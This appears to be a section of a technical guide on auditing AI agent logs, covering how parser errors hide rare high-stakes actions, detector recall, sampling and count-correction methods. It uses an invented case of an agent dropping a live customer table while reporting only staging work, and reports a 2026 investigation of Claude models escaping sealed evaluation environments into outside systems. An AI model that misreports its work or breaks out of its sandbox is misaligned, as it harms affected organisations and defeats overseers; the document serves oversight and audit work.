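A score applies to one parser and one kind of log, and either can change without anyone touching the parser's code. Four kinds of change call for a new test:

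- The agent gets a new model. It may word its messages differently, or write scripts where the old model ran single commands.
- The parser gets a new model. This isn't always the company's choice. When Qin and colleagues re-ran the LILAC parser, the version of GPT-3.5 it had originally used was no longer available, so they had to substitute another.
- The agent gets a new tool, whose arguments and outputs the parser has never processed.
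- The agent framework gets a new version, which may rename fields or add types of entry.

The old test set is useful for checking that a change to the parser hasn't broken anything. It contains no entries from new tools, though, so it can't show whether the parser handles them. Each new test also needs some freshly labelled entries.

Between tests, a company can watch for drift, meaning a gradual change in the logs that makes the parser less accurate. The most obvious sign is a rising share of unresolved records. It is better to track this share for each tool and agent version, because a serious problem with one of them can barely change the overall figure. In the invented month, 20,000 of the 1,000,000 actions are unresolved, or 2%. If a new tool handles 5,000 actions and the parser can't classify any of them, the overall share rises only to 2.5%, although the share for that tool is 100%.

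A sudden fall in unresolved records is also a warning sign, because a new parser model may be labeling actions that it should leave unresolved. Other warning signs are tool names that the parser has no rule for, more failed quotation checks, more disagreements between the rules and the model, and an action type that disappears from the records. Alarm thresholds can be based on each figure's normal week-to-week variation.

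For the parts of a log that have templates, Qin and colleagues offer a score that needs no labels. It is higher when messages resemble their own template more closely than they resemble neighbouring templates. Across 84 combinations of parser and dataset, it correlated at 0.65 with the template-level grouping score. A sudden drop in the score would be a reason to check the templates, but it measures similarity of wording and can't show whether a record is true.

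The most direct check is to compare the parser's counts with the target system's records. If the database's audit log shows 60 dropped tables in a week and the parser recorded 45, at least 15 are missing, and the identifiers or times in the audit log will help find them. Matching totals are less informative, because a missed deletion and a falsely recorded one cancel out.

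## How parsing errors hide rare, high-stakes actions

A parser that labelled all 50 high-stakes actions in the invented month as routine, and got everything else right, would be 99.995% accurate, as would a detector that never raised an alert. If a parser's only errors were confusing reading a file with listing a folder 50,000 times, it would be only 95% accurate but wouldn't miss any high-stakes actions.

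### How errors carry through to the alerts

Suppose the parser's recall for high-stakes actions is 0.90, and the detector's recall is 0.95 when the records are correct. If the detector never catches an action that the parser got wrong, the overall recall is the product of the two:

`0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855`

The parser records 45 of the 50 actions correctly, and the detector catches about 43 of those. Five of the seven missed actions never reach the detector in a form it can recognise, so even a perfect detector would miss them. A company that tests its detector only on correct records will measure 95% recall and have no reason to suspect that the real figure is lower.

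A detector may catch some misparsed actions by another route, for example with a rule that flags everything done under an administrator's login. If *p* is the parser's recall, *d* the detector's recall on correct records and *s* the share of misparsed actions it still catches, then:

`overall recall = p × d + (1 − p) × s`

With *s* at 0.3, the overall recall rises from 0.855 to 0.885.

A detector can also use unresolved records to catch more high-stakes actions. In the test set from the previous section, the parser got 28 of 40 high-stakes actions right, marked 7 as unresolved and got 5 wrong without any warning. A detector that skips unresolved records would have an overall recall of 0.70 × 0.95, or about 0.67. If it treats them as possible high-stakes actions and catches them equally often, recall rises to 0.875 × 0.95, or about 0.83. This produces more false alarms but requires no change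 to the parser.

Parsers also record some routine actions as high-stakes. If a parser does this to 0.1% of the 999,950 routine actions, about 1,000 false records join the 45 true ones, for a precision of just over 4%. A detector with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand had about the same precision in the first section, but here the errors come from the parser. The false records contain the same values as true ones, so no rule that reads only the records can separate them. For half of the high-stakes records to be real, the parser could mislabel at most about one routine action in 22,000.

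For an audit, missing a high-stakes action is again a bigger problem than recording a false one. A high-stakes action recorded as routine is much harder to find, because it looks like almost a million other records. The monthly count will also be wrong, with 1,045 high-stakes actions instead of 50. The next section explains how to correct the count.

### Patterns that need several events

Some detection rules look for a combination of events. A rule for cases like the dropped customer table might need all five of these:

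- a request to work in staging
- a connection to the live database
- a table deletion
- a result showing that the deletion succeeded
- a report that mentions only staging

If the parser gets each event right with probability 0.90 and its errors are independent, it gets all five events in the pattern right with probability 0.90⁵, or about 0.59. Out of 50 cases of the pattern, about 30 would still match the rule.

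Errors in the same run are rarely independent, though. If the agent used an unfamiliar tool or the logging software cut the log short, the parser will probably get several events wrong together. If it gets all five events wrong in 10% of runs and none wrong in the others, 90% of the patterns remain intact. If each event is still wrong in 10% of runs but no run has more than one error, only 50% do. Recall of 0.90 for single events can therefore mean anything from 0.50 to 0.90 for the whole pattern, and a company has to score whole patterns on its test runs to find the actual figure.

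Clustered errors hide fewer patterns, but they hide the same ones every time. If the parser can't parse the output of one deployment tool, it may miss every deletion made through that tool. Clustering also makes a second parser less useful. Two parsers that each miss 10% of high-stakes actions independently will together miss only 1%, but if the same unusual wording causes both to fail, they will miss the same 10%.

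A rule can tolerate some missing events, but not the connection to the live database, because without it the other four events look like an ordinary staging cleanup. A rule that requires the connection and at least three of the other four events would match 85% of cases if errors were independent, but it would raise more false alarms than a rule that requires all five.

### Why errors fall on rare actions

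These calculations used the parser's recall for high-stakes actions, which is often much lower than its overall recall. The parser in the previous section had an overall recall of 97% but found only 75% of dropped tables. With the detector's recall of 95%, the two together would catch about 71% of dropped tables, but a calculation using the parser's overall recall would put that figure at 92%.

Parsing errors hide rare actions partly because the parser has few examples of them. *TRAIL* (Hodaeian, Li and Chen, 2026) studied templates with fewer than five messages in the Loghub-2.0 collection. These made up 20% of the templates but only 1,446 of about 50 million messages. One of these templates, for repeated login failures, appeared twice in 16.6 million lines.

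All five parsers tested did worse on rare log messages than on the others. Drain's parsing accuracy was 0.44 on the other messages and 0.21 on the rare ones. EFParser, the strongest existing parser on the rare messages, fell from 0.80 to 0.67. If a log mentions a dropped table called "customers" only once, the parser may treat the name as fixed text and leave the event record's target field empty.

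TRAIL, Hodaeian and colleagues' parser, creates extra versions of a rare message by swapping in new values, such as a different IP address, before it works out the template. This raised parsing accuracy on rare messages to 0.80. But TRAIL only varies values that match one of 15 patterns for common items such as file paths and user names, and a table name would probably match none of them.

Rare messages also tend to contain unfamiliar words. Le and Zhang (2021), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing*, split the log of the Blue Gene/L supercomputer by time and checked the last 40% for words that were absent from the first 60%. Only 8.5% of the later messages contained a new word, but those messages produced 87% of the later templates, or kinds of message. A parser tuned on the earlier part would therefore have met unfamiliar words in most kinds of later message. Giving an agent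 a new tool could easily cause the same problem.

A parser may also merge a serious message with a harmless one. In the same supercomputer log, Drain turned "machine check enable" and "machine check interrupt" into the single template `machine check *`. The first message is normal and the second indicates a fault. A detector that reads only the template has to flag both or neither. Le and Zhang found the same problem with `floating point * *`, which covered one kind of fault and several harmless messages.

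In tests by Hodaeian and colleagues, Drain usually kept a rare message separate but misjudged which of its words could change. Its grouping accuracy on rare messages was 0.98, but it got only 21% of their templates right. Merging is therefore probably not the main problem for rare messages. Merging also affects common messages, since the template `machine check *` covered 6,594 of them.

People sometimes exclude rare messages deliberately. *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025) describes a test in which a language model wrote background notes on log templates to help an anomaly detector. To limit the cost, the researchers used only templates that appeared more than 10 times. This cutoff is reasonable for comparing parsers, but in an audit it could remove many of the actions auditors are looking for.

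### What experiments on conventional logs found

The main experiments on how parsing errors affect detection date from 2016 to 2023 and use logs from conventional software.

*An Evaluation Study on Log Parsing and Its Use in Log Mining* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) ran the same anomaly detector on the output of three log parsers and on the correct templates. The data were 11 million messages from HDFS, Hadoop's file system, describing 575,061 operations, 16,838 of which people had labelled as anomalies. The researchers also gave each parser an F1 score for how well it grouped the messages.

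| Parser | Grouping F1 | Real anomalies found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLCT | 0.83 | 10,935 | 7,515 |
| LogSig | 0.87 | 10,678 | 413 |
| IPLoM | 0.99 | 10,720 | 278 |
| Correct templates | 1.00 | 11,195 | 278 |

SLCT's parsing accuracy was only four points below LogSig's, but it caused 18 times as many false alarms. LogSig's accuracy was 12 points below IPLoM's, yet the detector's results were nearly the same with either parser. He et al. concluded that detection is sensitive to parsing errors on a few critical events. The results fit that conclusion, but they did not test it by changing only those events.

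The number of real anomalies found barely changed, and was slightly higher with SLCT's output than with LogSig's. In this experiment, bad parsing mostly added false alarms. This may be because the detector gave extra weight to rare event types, so a parser that split a common event into several false rare ones would make ordinary operations look unusual. Even with perfect templates, the detector missed a third of the anomalies, so parsing was far from its only problem.

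Le and Zhang tested the effect of errors more directly. They replaced every wrong template in the supercomputer log with the right one and reran two detectors. F1 improved by an average of 29% for one and 25% for the other.

Khan and colleagues ran a much broader test in 2023, with 13 parsers and seven detectors, five of which used deep learning. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between the parsers' scores on the three accuracy measures from the previous section and the detectors' F1. No combination reached 0.7, their threshold for a strong correlation. A few came close on the HDFS logs, with a maximum of 0.66, so better parsing tended to go with better detection for some detectors. On the Hadoop logs, most of the correlations they could calculate were negative.

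Two parsers had similar grouping accuracy on HDFS, 0.37 and 0.40, but DeepLog, a detector that learns which event usually comes next, had an F1 of 0.73 with one and 0.10 with the other. The researchers found that the two parsers had parsed different messages correctly.

They also give an opposite case from Hadoop, in which grouping accuracy was 0.12 for one parser and 0.77 for another, while DeepLog's F1 was 0.98 with both. This is much weaker evidence than it appears. The test set contained only 11 logs, ten of them abnormal, and DeepLog flagged all 11 whichever parser it used. Any detector that flags everything would have an F1 of about 0.95 on those logs. (The paper's own results table lists 0.947 instead of 0.98.)

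The third dataset, from OpenStack, had four abnormal logs out of 2,068. None of the detectors found them, and the researchers left the dataset out of their analysis. It is the closest of the three to an auditor's problem, though the high-stakes actions in the invented month are almost 40 times rarer than its abnormal logs. Without OpenStack, the study's conclusion rests mainly on HDFS, which the researchers had to cut from 11 million messages to 300,000 because one detector was too slow.

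Which errors a parser makes may matter more than how many it makes, which would explain why the three studies seem to disagree about whether parsing accuracy matters. Le and Zhang corrected all the errors, including the harmful ones, so detection improved. Khan and colleagues compared scores that count harmful and harmless errors equally, so the scores predicted detection poorly. SLCT and LogSig made similar numbers of errors, but SLCT's were apparently much more harmful to that detector.

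The choice of parser still matters when language models do the detecting. In the 2025 test with background notes, the detector did best with Drain's templates, and its performance had little relation to the number of templates a parser produced. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of language models in network and IT operations, recommends reporting what happens when parsers disagree, along with their accuracy. This would also be useful in audits, because two parsers with the same accuracy may disagree on the records of rare, high-stakes actions.

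### Distinguishability

Shin, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding the Relationship between Log Parsing and Anomaly Detection*, define the property that a detector needs from a parser. They treat a parser as a function τ that converts each message *m* to a result τ(*m*). A log is a sequence of messages, so the parser converts it to a sequence of results:

`τ(⟨m₁, m₂, …, mₙ⟩) = ⟨τ(m₁), τ(m₂), …, τ(mₙ)⟩`

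Let *N* be the set of normal logs and *A* the set of abnormal ones. The parser distinguishes them if and only if:

`τ(N) ∩ τ(A) = ∅`

If a normal log and an abnormal one look identical after parsing, a detector that reads only the parsed logs must get at least one of them wrong.

The running example compares two short runs. In the normal run, the agent connects to the host `db-staging` and drops the table `scratch_9`. In the other, it connects to `db-live` and drops `customers`. The table below shows what four parsers might pass to the detector.

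| Parser | Normal run | Serious run | Distinguishable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct templates, values discarded | `Connected to *`, `DROP TABLE *` | `Connected to *`, `DROP TABLE *` | No |
| Wrong templates, host treated as fixed text | `Connected to db-staging`, `DROP TABLE *` | `Connected to db-live`, `DROP TABLE *` | Yes |
| Event record, environment from the agent's message | Drop table, staging | Drop table, staging | No |
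| Event record, environment from the connection | Drop table, staging | Drop table, production | Yes |

A less accurate parser can lead to better detection. The first parser would get a perfect score for its templates, but a detector couldn't use its output to find the serious run. The second would lose points for treating the host as fixed text, but that mistake would let a detector tell the two runs apart.

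Distinguishability is necessary but not enough, because unparsed text always has it as long as the original logs differ. Shin and colleagues therefore also require the parser to use as few different results as possible while keeping normal and abnormal logs apart. The parser LogCluster shows why this matters. In tests by Khan and colleagues, it produced 39,998 templates for the HDFS logs, where the correct number was 26. Hardly any of its templates appeared in both normal and abnormal logs, but detection was poor, probably because the detectors had far too many event types to learn from.

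Khan and colleagues also tested distinguishability directly by making a second version of each parser's output that differed in this property. If the output kept normal and abnormal logs apart, they merged its most common templates, one after another, until at least one normal log became identical to an abnormal one. If the output already had such overlaps, they removed the few overlapping logs. They then trained and tested every detector on both versions. These are the average F1 scores on HDFS.

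| Detector | Distinguishable | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| LogAnomaly | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| LogRobust | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| CNN | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| PLELog | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.62 |

Every detector did worse on average with the indistinguishable version, and the differences were statistically significant. But the experiment probably overstates the effect of distinguishability itself. A parser's output counts as indistinguishable if even one pair of logs overlaps, and one pair could hardly lower F1 by 0.17. Much of the drop probably came from merging the most common templates, which also made many logs harder to tell apart even though they were still technically different.

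The researchers also tried a graded score based on the share of templates that appear in only normal or only abnormal logs. On the supercomputer log, its correlation with detection ranged from −0.13 to 0.70, depending on the detector, so it is not yet a reliable replacement for accuracy.

Auditors of agent logs can run a simpler test. They take a known high-stakes action, find or stage the most similar routine action, and parse both. They then compare the fields that the detector reads, leaving out identifiers and times, which differ between any two records. If the remaining fields are identical, the parser has to change before anyone spends time on the detector. If they differ and the detector still misses the high-stakes action, the fault is in the detector.

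The definition applies only if the two runs differ in the raw log. If the connection line is missing, their logs may be identical, and then no parser can distinguish the runs.

### Detecting serious actions without parsing

If parsing loses information, a detector could read the original text instead. Le and Zhang built such a detector, NeuralLog, which uses a language model to turn each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A second model then reads a sequence of messages and classifies it as normal or abnormal. To measure what parsing loses, they also gave the second model parsed input, either the ID numbers of Drain's templates or the templates' text. The table shows F1 on four logs.

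| Input | Blue Gene/L | Thunderbird | HDFS | Spirit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template numbers | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Template text | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Original messages | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Reading the original messages helped most on the two logs that Drain parsed badly, Blue Gene/L and Thunderbird, and made little difference on the other two. Most of the gain on Blue Gene/L came from giving the detector the template's words instead of a number, so a company that parses its logs should at least keep the wording.

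The evidence is mixed. Khan and colleagues cite another study by Wu and others in which detectors generally did better with Drain's templates than with unparsed text, although some deep learning models did about equally well with either.

NeuralLog also discards some information. It removes numbers and punctuation, so "Deleted 4 rows" and "Deleted 40000 rows" become identical. By the definition above, it can fail to distinguish logs just as a parser can. It also trains on labelled logs, and the Blue Gene/L log contained 348,460 anomalous messages. An auditor with 50 high-stakes actions in a month has far too few examples to train a detector this way.

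Current language models need much less training and can read a transcript directly. *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares such models on three public datasets. It criticises parsing, as Le and Zhang do, because parsing may add errors and lose meaning. It also argues against choosing a model on accuracy alone, because models with similar accuracy can differ widely in the computing resources they need.

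At the prices in the earlier example, having a model read the whole invented month of logs would cost about $2,000 in input. Output would cost little if the model wrote only a short verdict on each suspicious action, instead of 1.5 million records. But the company would have no records to count or search, and would have to pay for another pass through the logs to answer each new question. The model could also treat the agent's claim that it had "tidied up staging" as true.

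A detector of this kind works better alongside the event records than as a replacement for them. Suppose it catches 70% of high-stakes actions, the record-based detector catches 85.5%, and their misses are independent. Together they would catch nearly 96%. The real gain would be smaller, because some misleading summaries would cause both to miss the same actions.

### The missing experiment on agent logs

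As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied parsing errors on AI agents' logs and measured how detection changes. The arithmetic in this section applies to any log, but the size of the effect on agent logs is unknown.

Recent agent benchmarks convert logs before testing anything else, but they don't test the conversion. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), which looks for defects in how coding agents work, uses fixed rules to turn each log into a series of standard events. It describes this step as a common interface and explicitly excludes it from what the benchmark measures.

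*OpenClawBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs for testing anomaly detection, converts each run into steps containing the agent's planning text, its action and the response. It uses the converted runs for both labelling and testing, so an action lost in conversion could be missing from both the labels and the detector's input. In that case, the detector's score wouldn't show the loss.

Wang and colleagues describe a related risk in tools that shorten long agent logs before analysing them. If a tool removes the decisive part of a run too early, no later step can recover it.

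The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, because *OpenClawBench* already links its converted steps to the original sessions. Researchers could label high-stakes actions using those sessions and the target systems' own records, then introduce one type of error at a time into the converted runs. They might merge two action types in one test, change "production" to "staging" in another, and delete steps in a third. If they kept the detector and the number of errors constant, they could compare the changes in recall to find which type of error hides the most high-stakes actions.

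## Estimating missed actions and correcting counts

An auditor who checks every alert learns how many were false, but not how many serious actions raised no alert. Those actions are among the records the parser labelled routine. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) describes a similar process at Waymo, the self-driving car company, where people review events an algorithm picked out of driving data. For simplicity, the paper assumes the algorithm missed nothing. If it did miss some events, the estimated rates are too low, however careful the reviewers are.

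*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review found 23 defects in them. A review limited to the gate's alerts would have found none of these. Only crashes, missing replies and fixed checks could trigger the gate, which did not use the quality scores that a language model had given the same conversations.

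Dubois and colleagues therefore advise reviewing some of the cases that a scanner did not flag. The difficulty is how many.

### Random samples and the rule of three

The simplest approach is to read a random sample of the records labelled routine. Suppose reviewers read *n* of them and find no high-stakes actions. If a share *p* of these records really were high-stakes, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible:

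`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n`

This is the rule of three. Zero misses in *n* samples means, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

In the invented month, 1,000 clean reviews would leave room for 3,000 hidden high-stakes actions, although the month had only 50 in total. Bounding the misses at ten in a million takes about 300,000 clean reviews. At a minute each, that is 5,000 hours of reading. (The rule is slightly too cautious when the sample is a large part of the log, and about 260,000 would be enough here, which is not much of a relief.)

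The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every high-stakes action they read. If they catch only a share of them, the bound becomes 3 divided by the product of *n* and that share. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) calculates that ruling out a violation rate above 5% takes about 60 clean transcripts with a perfect reviewer, 75 with one who catches 80% of violations, and 120 with a scanner that catches half.

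Human reviewers may also catch only half of the cases they look for. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones on average. Majority votes of seven students did even worse, because adding voters makes the result less accurate when each voter is usually wrong. Professional log reviewers may do better than students, but they would be looking for something far rarer than one case in ten.

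Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on a medical labeling platform, where workers get feedback on some images with known answers. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when only 20% were. An auditor could similarly mix known high-stakes records into the review queue, and could also count how many of them the reviewers catch.

### Sampling the riskiest records more heavily

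Reviewers can avoid much of this work if they can predict where the misses are. In stratified sampling, they divide the records into groups (strata) and sample some more heavily than others.

Suppose that in the invented month, 10,000 records from runs with write access to production involve a risky tool, have an unresolved field or caused two parsers to disagree. If reviewers read a random 3,000 of these and find no misses, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one miss per 1,000 records, or about ten among the 10,000. Getting the same bound of ten misses for the whole log would require reading 100 times as many records.

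Those 3,000 reviews provide no evidence about the other 990,000 records. Even if reviewers checked 3,000 of those records and found no misses, there could still be 990 misses among them. Evidence that those records are harmless has to come mostly from other sources, such as the database's own log of deletions. Investigators often search in stages for the same reason, as the next section describes.

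A poor choice of strata wastes effort but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as reviewers sample every stratum. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes this point about using a classifier to sort online comments before people label a sample. The classifier can be inaccurate because people decide the final label of each sampled comment.

When reviewers find misses, each one must be weighted by the number of records it represents. Three misses in a sample of 3,000 records from a stratum of 10,000 suggest about ten misses in the stratum. Without weighting, an estimate of recall can be badly distorted. Mohl and colleagues oversampled transcripts that their scanners had flagged, because violations were rare. One scanner, which looked for unclear instructions about answer formats, had caught 14 of the 20 violations that people confirmed in the sample,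 or 70%. After weighting, its estimated recall was 25%, because each unflagged transcript in the sample represented many that nobody had read.

### Seeded events

Mohl and colleagues suggest using about 100 confirmed cases to measure recall directly, but they had trouble finding that many even with the extra sampling. At a base rate of one in 20,000, reviewers would have to read about two million random records to find 100 high-stakes actions.

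Seeded events are a cheaper way to estimate the parser's recall. The company mixes logs of staged high-stakes actions into the real logs before parsing, and estimates recall from the share of staged actions that the parser recovers. It can reuse the staged runs that provide reference labels, as long as nobody used them to develop the parser. It must remove the seeded events from its monthly counts afterwards.

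If the parser recovers 54 of 60 seeds, its estimated recall is 0.90, with a 95% interval of about 0.80 to 0.95. Halving that interval would take about four times as many seeds. The test set in the section on scoring has only 40 high-stakes actions, so its 5 silent errors are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 26%. A test that small could distinguish two parsers only if their error rates differed greatly.

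The interval accounts only for chance, and the larger risk is that seeds are easier to parse than real cases. An engineer seeding a table deletion will probably give the agent a clear instruction and a standard tool, but a real deletion may have neither. Mohl and colleagues had this problem when they tried to create examples of cheating by giving agents the solutions to test tasks. The transcripts rarely showed clearly that the agents had the solution. When the researchers instructed agents to reveal it, scanners flagged almost every case, but those transcripts were much less realistic.

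It helps to base seeds on past incidents and to report recall separately for each kind of action. For example, if 40 of the 60 seeds were direct SQL commands, of which the parser found 39, and 20 were scripts, of which it found 15, recall is 0.98 for direct commands and 0.75 for scripts. If half of the real high-stakes actions happen inside scripts, overall recall is about 0.86, not the 0.90 measured across all seeds. Seeds still can't include kinds of action that nobody has thought of.

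### Two parsers and capture–recapture

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch has tags. An auditor can do the same with two parsers. The share of parser B's real finds that parser A also found is an estimate of A's recall, which leads to:

`estimated total = found by A × found by B / found by both`

Suppose parser A finds 45 real high-stakes actions, parser B finds 40, and 36 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 45 × 40 / 36, or 50. Together the parsers found 49 different actions, so about one is still missing.

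People have to verify every record the parsers find before applying the formula. If each parser also added 1,000 false records, and few of these were the same, the overlap would barely grow and the formula would give a total of about 29,000.

The formula works if the two parsers miss actions independently. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), which applies the method to disease registries, warns that this assumption is often questionable. Suppose 10 of the 50 high-stakes actions went through a deployment tool that neither parser can read. Of the other 40, A finds 36 and B finds 30, including 27 that A also finds. The formula gives an estimate of 40, and an auditor couldn't tell from the counts that ten more actions exist.

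Methods that work differently are less likely to miss the same things. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested two checkers on 140 data items with planted faults. A fixed program based on the data's documentation flagged 92 and a language model flagged 65. Both flagged 45 of the same items, so together they flagged 112. From these counts, capture–recapture would estimate the total at 133, slightly below the actual 140.

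Using two language models as the parsers is riskier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, particularly if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, so replacing both parsers with better models could make the estimate worse. In another of Dong's tests, 20 readings by three families of models missed 57 of 110 defective programs. Two model raters judged that the written specification didn't settle what the program should do in 44 of those 57 cases. Log parsers fail together in a similar way when the connection line is missing from the log.

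Searches for software bugs show the same clustering. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller et al., 2026) compared the bugs that coding agents found in 20 code repositories with those that the maintainers later fixed. Within the same type of bug, repeated runs of one model overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes. Most of the agents' findings were real bugs, so applying capture–recapture to two of these runs would give a total that looked precise but left out many of the bugs the maintainers fixed.

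When two searches tend to miss the same items, the estimate is too low, so it is a rough minimum. In *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), a keyword search flagged 49 markets, a search by meaning flagged 56, and 30 markets appeared in both, giving an estimated total of 91 (95% interval 78 to 104). Because its searches may miss the same markets, the paper uses this estimate to diagnose the searches' failures, not as a total.

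The two sources can also be human reviewers. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label defects in a sample of 80 conversations with the ordering agent. One found 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common, which suggests a total of about 17. For an audit, though, the best source to pair with a parser is usually the target system's own log, because it doesn't depend on the agent's text.

### Correcting a count with Rogan–Gladen

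In the previous section's example, the company had 1,045 records of high-stakes actions, of which only 45 were real. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening, estimates the true number of high-stakes actions from such a count without anyone checking individual records. It requires the parser's recall and its specificity, the share of routine actions it correctly labels routine.

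The parser flags some real cases and some routine ones:

`flagged share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)`

Solving for the true share gives the correction, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show for language models that grade other models' answers:

`true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)`

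With recall of 0.90 and specificity of 0.999, the 1,045 flagged records correct to about 50. A tiny change in specificity ruins the result.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated high-stakes actions |
|---|---|
| 0.9991 | 161 |
| 0.9990 | 50 |
| 0.9989 | −61 |

The estimate is negative whenever the assumed number of false records exceeds the number of records flagged. Some researchers then replace it with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when estimating how often reviews of scientific papers make similar points. An audit that did this would report no high-stakes actions for a month that had 50.

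A test set of 1,000 actions can't measure specificity to four decimal places. Even if the company knew it exactly, chance alone could move the number of false records by about 60 in either direction in a month, which is more than the number of real cases. A parser that flags nothing gives the correction even less information. Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction could only give an estimate of zero or less for their silent gate, despite the 23 defects.

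The correction works much better for common actions. Suppose the parser recorded 108,000 deletions of rows and files in the month, with recall of 0.936 and specificity of 0.9944. The corrected count is about 110,000. Changing the specificity by 0.0001 changes that count by about 100, much as in the table, but here that is only about 0.1% of the total.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking recall plus specificity minus one before trusting a correction, because the estimate becomes unstable when that figure is small. This check is sensible but not enough for rare actions. In the invented month, the estimate fails even though the figure is 0.90, which looks excellent.

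Fiedler's warning about reusing error rates is more useful to an auditor. On biology questions, one judge's score on this measure was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's, and a comparison that applied the same error rates to both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. So a company that measured its parser's error rates on one agent should measure them again before correcting another agent's counts.

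When an action is rare, each flagged record needs to be checked individually. Reading all 1,045 flagged records would identify the 45 real ones, and the corrected count would then no longer depend on specificity. Dividing 45 by the recall measured on the seeded events gives an estimate of 50 real actions, or between 47 and 56 using the ends of the recall interval. Chance adds some further uncertainty, and the estimate will be too low if the seeded events were easier to detect than real ones.

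### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that needs no separate estimates of recall and specificity. The parser labels the whole log, and people label a small random sample of it. The average difference between the two sets of labels in the sample then corrects the parser's total:

`corrected share = parser's share in the full log − (parser's share in the sample − people's share in the sample)`

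In the earlier example, the parser counted 108,000 deletions. Reviewers label a random 2,000 actions and find 218 deletions, while the parser recorded 214 in the same sample. The parser therefore undercounted by 0.2% of actions, which adds 2,000 deletions across the full log and brings the corrected total to 110,000. If the reviewers and parser disagreed on 24 of the 2,000 actions, the 95% interval is about 5,000 on either side of that total. The reviewers' labels alone would give an estimate of 109,000, give or take about 14,000. Including the parser's records makes the estimate much more precise, even though some of them are wrong.

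That gain depends on the parser being fairly accurate. *PPI++* (2023) notes that when predictions are poor, the original method can give wider intervals than the human labels alone. It adds a weight that reduces the influence of a bad parser. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen when both use the same kind of labelled sample.

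This correction doesn't solve the problem of rare actions either. A random sample of 2,000 would probably contain no real high-stakes actions and about two false records of them. Each false record in the sample lowers the corrected total by 500, so three would lower a count of 1,045 to −455.

### Which method supports which claim

| Method | Claim it can support | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every alert | "45 of the 1,045 flagged records are real" | Reviewers judge each record correctly |
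| Random sample of routine records | "Fewer than 3 in *n* routine records hide a high-stakes action" | Zero misses found, by reviewers who would recognise one |
| Stratified sample | "At most about ten misses among these 10,000 records" | Applies only to the strata that reviewers sampled |
| Seeded events | "The parser finds 80% to 95% of actions like these" | Real cases resemble the seeds |
| Capture–recapture | "At least about 50 high-stakes actions happened" | Verified finds from two sources with few shared blind spots |
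| Rogan–Gladen | "About 110,000 deletions of rows and files happened" | A common action, with error rates measured on the same kind of log |
| Prediction-powered inference | "110,000 deletions, give or take 5,000" | A common action and a random labelled sample from the same log |

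## Auditing a large archive of agent logs

Those estimates cover only collected logs. A large archive can contain millions of transcripts from many teams and tools, and it is easy to leave some out. In one of the biggest searches of 2026, the AI company Anthropic at first missed a serious incident because the search did not include the incident's transcript.

### The procedure

Dubois and colleagues describe seven steps for analysing logs, and Kirgis and colleagues set out four principles. Both groups write mainly for researchers who test AI models and want to know whether to trust a test score. An auditor looking for rare actions in a huge archive can adapt their advice into eight steps:

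1. Fix the question, in a form that has a yes or no answer for each action.
2. List every source of logs, and check the list against an independent record.
3. Read a sample by hand.
4. Write a scanner and validate it. A scanner is any automated check that looks for a pattern in logs, from a text search to a language model.
5. Run a cheap, wide filter over everything.
6. Run a costlier scanner on whatever the filter passes.
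7. Verify each finding in the raw log.
8. Record what nobody searched.

Three investigations from the summer of 2026 are useful tests of these steps. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching for cybersecurity evaluations in which its Claude models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a model had gained access to an outside organisation's systems. The company later found a fourth and extended the search to about 481 million transcripts.

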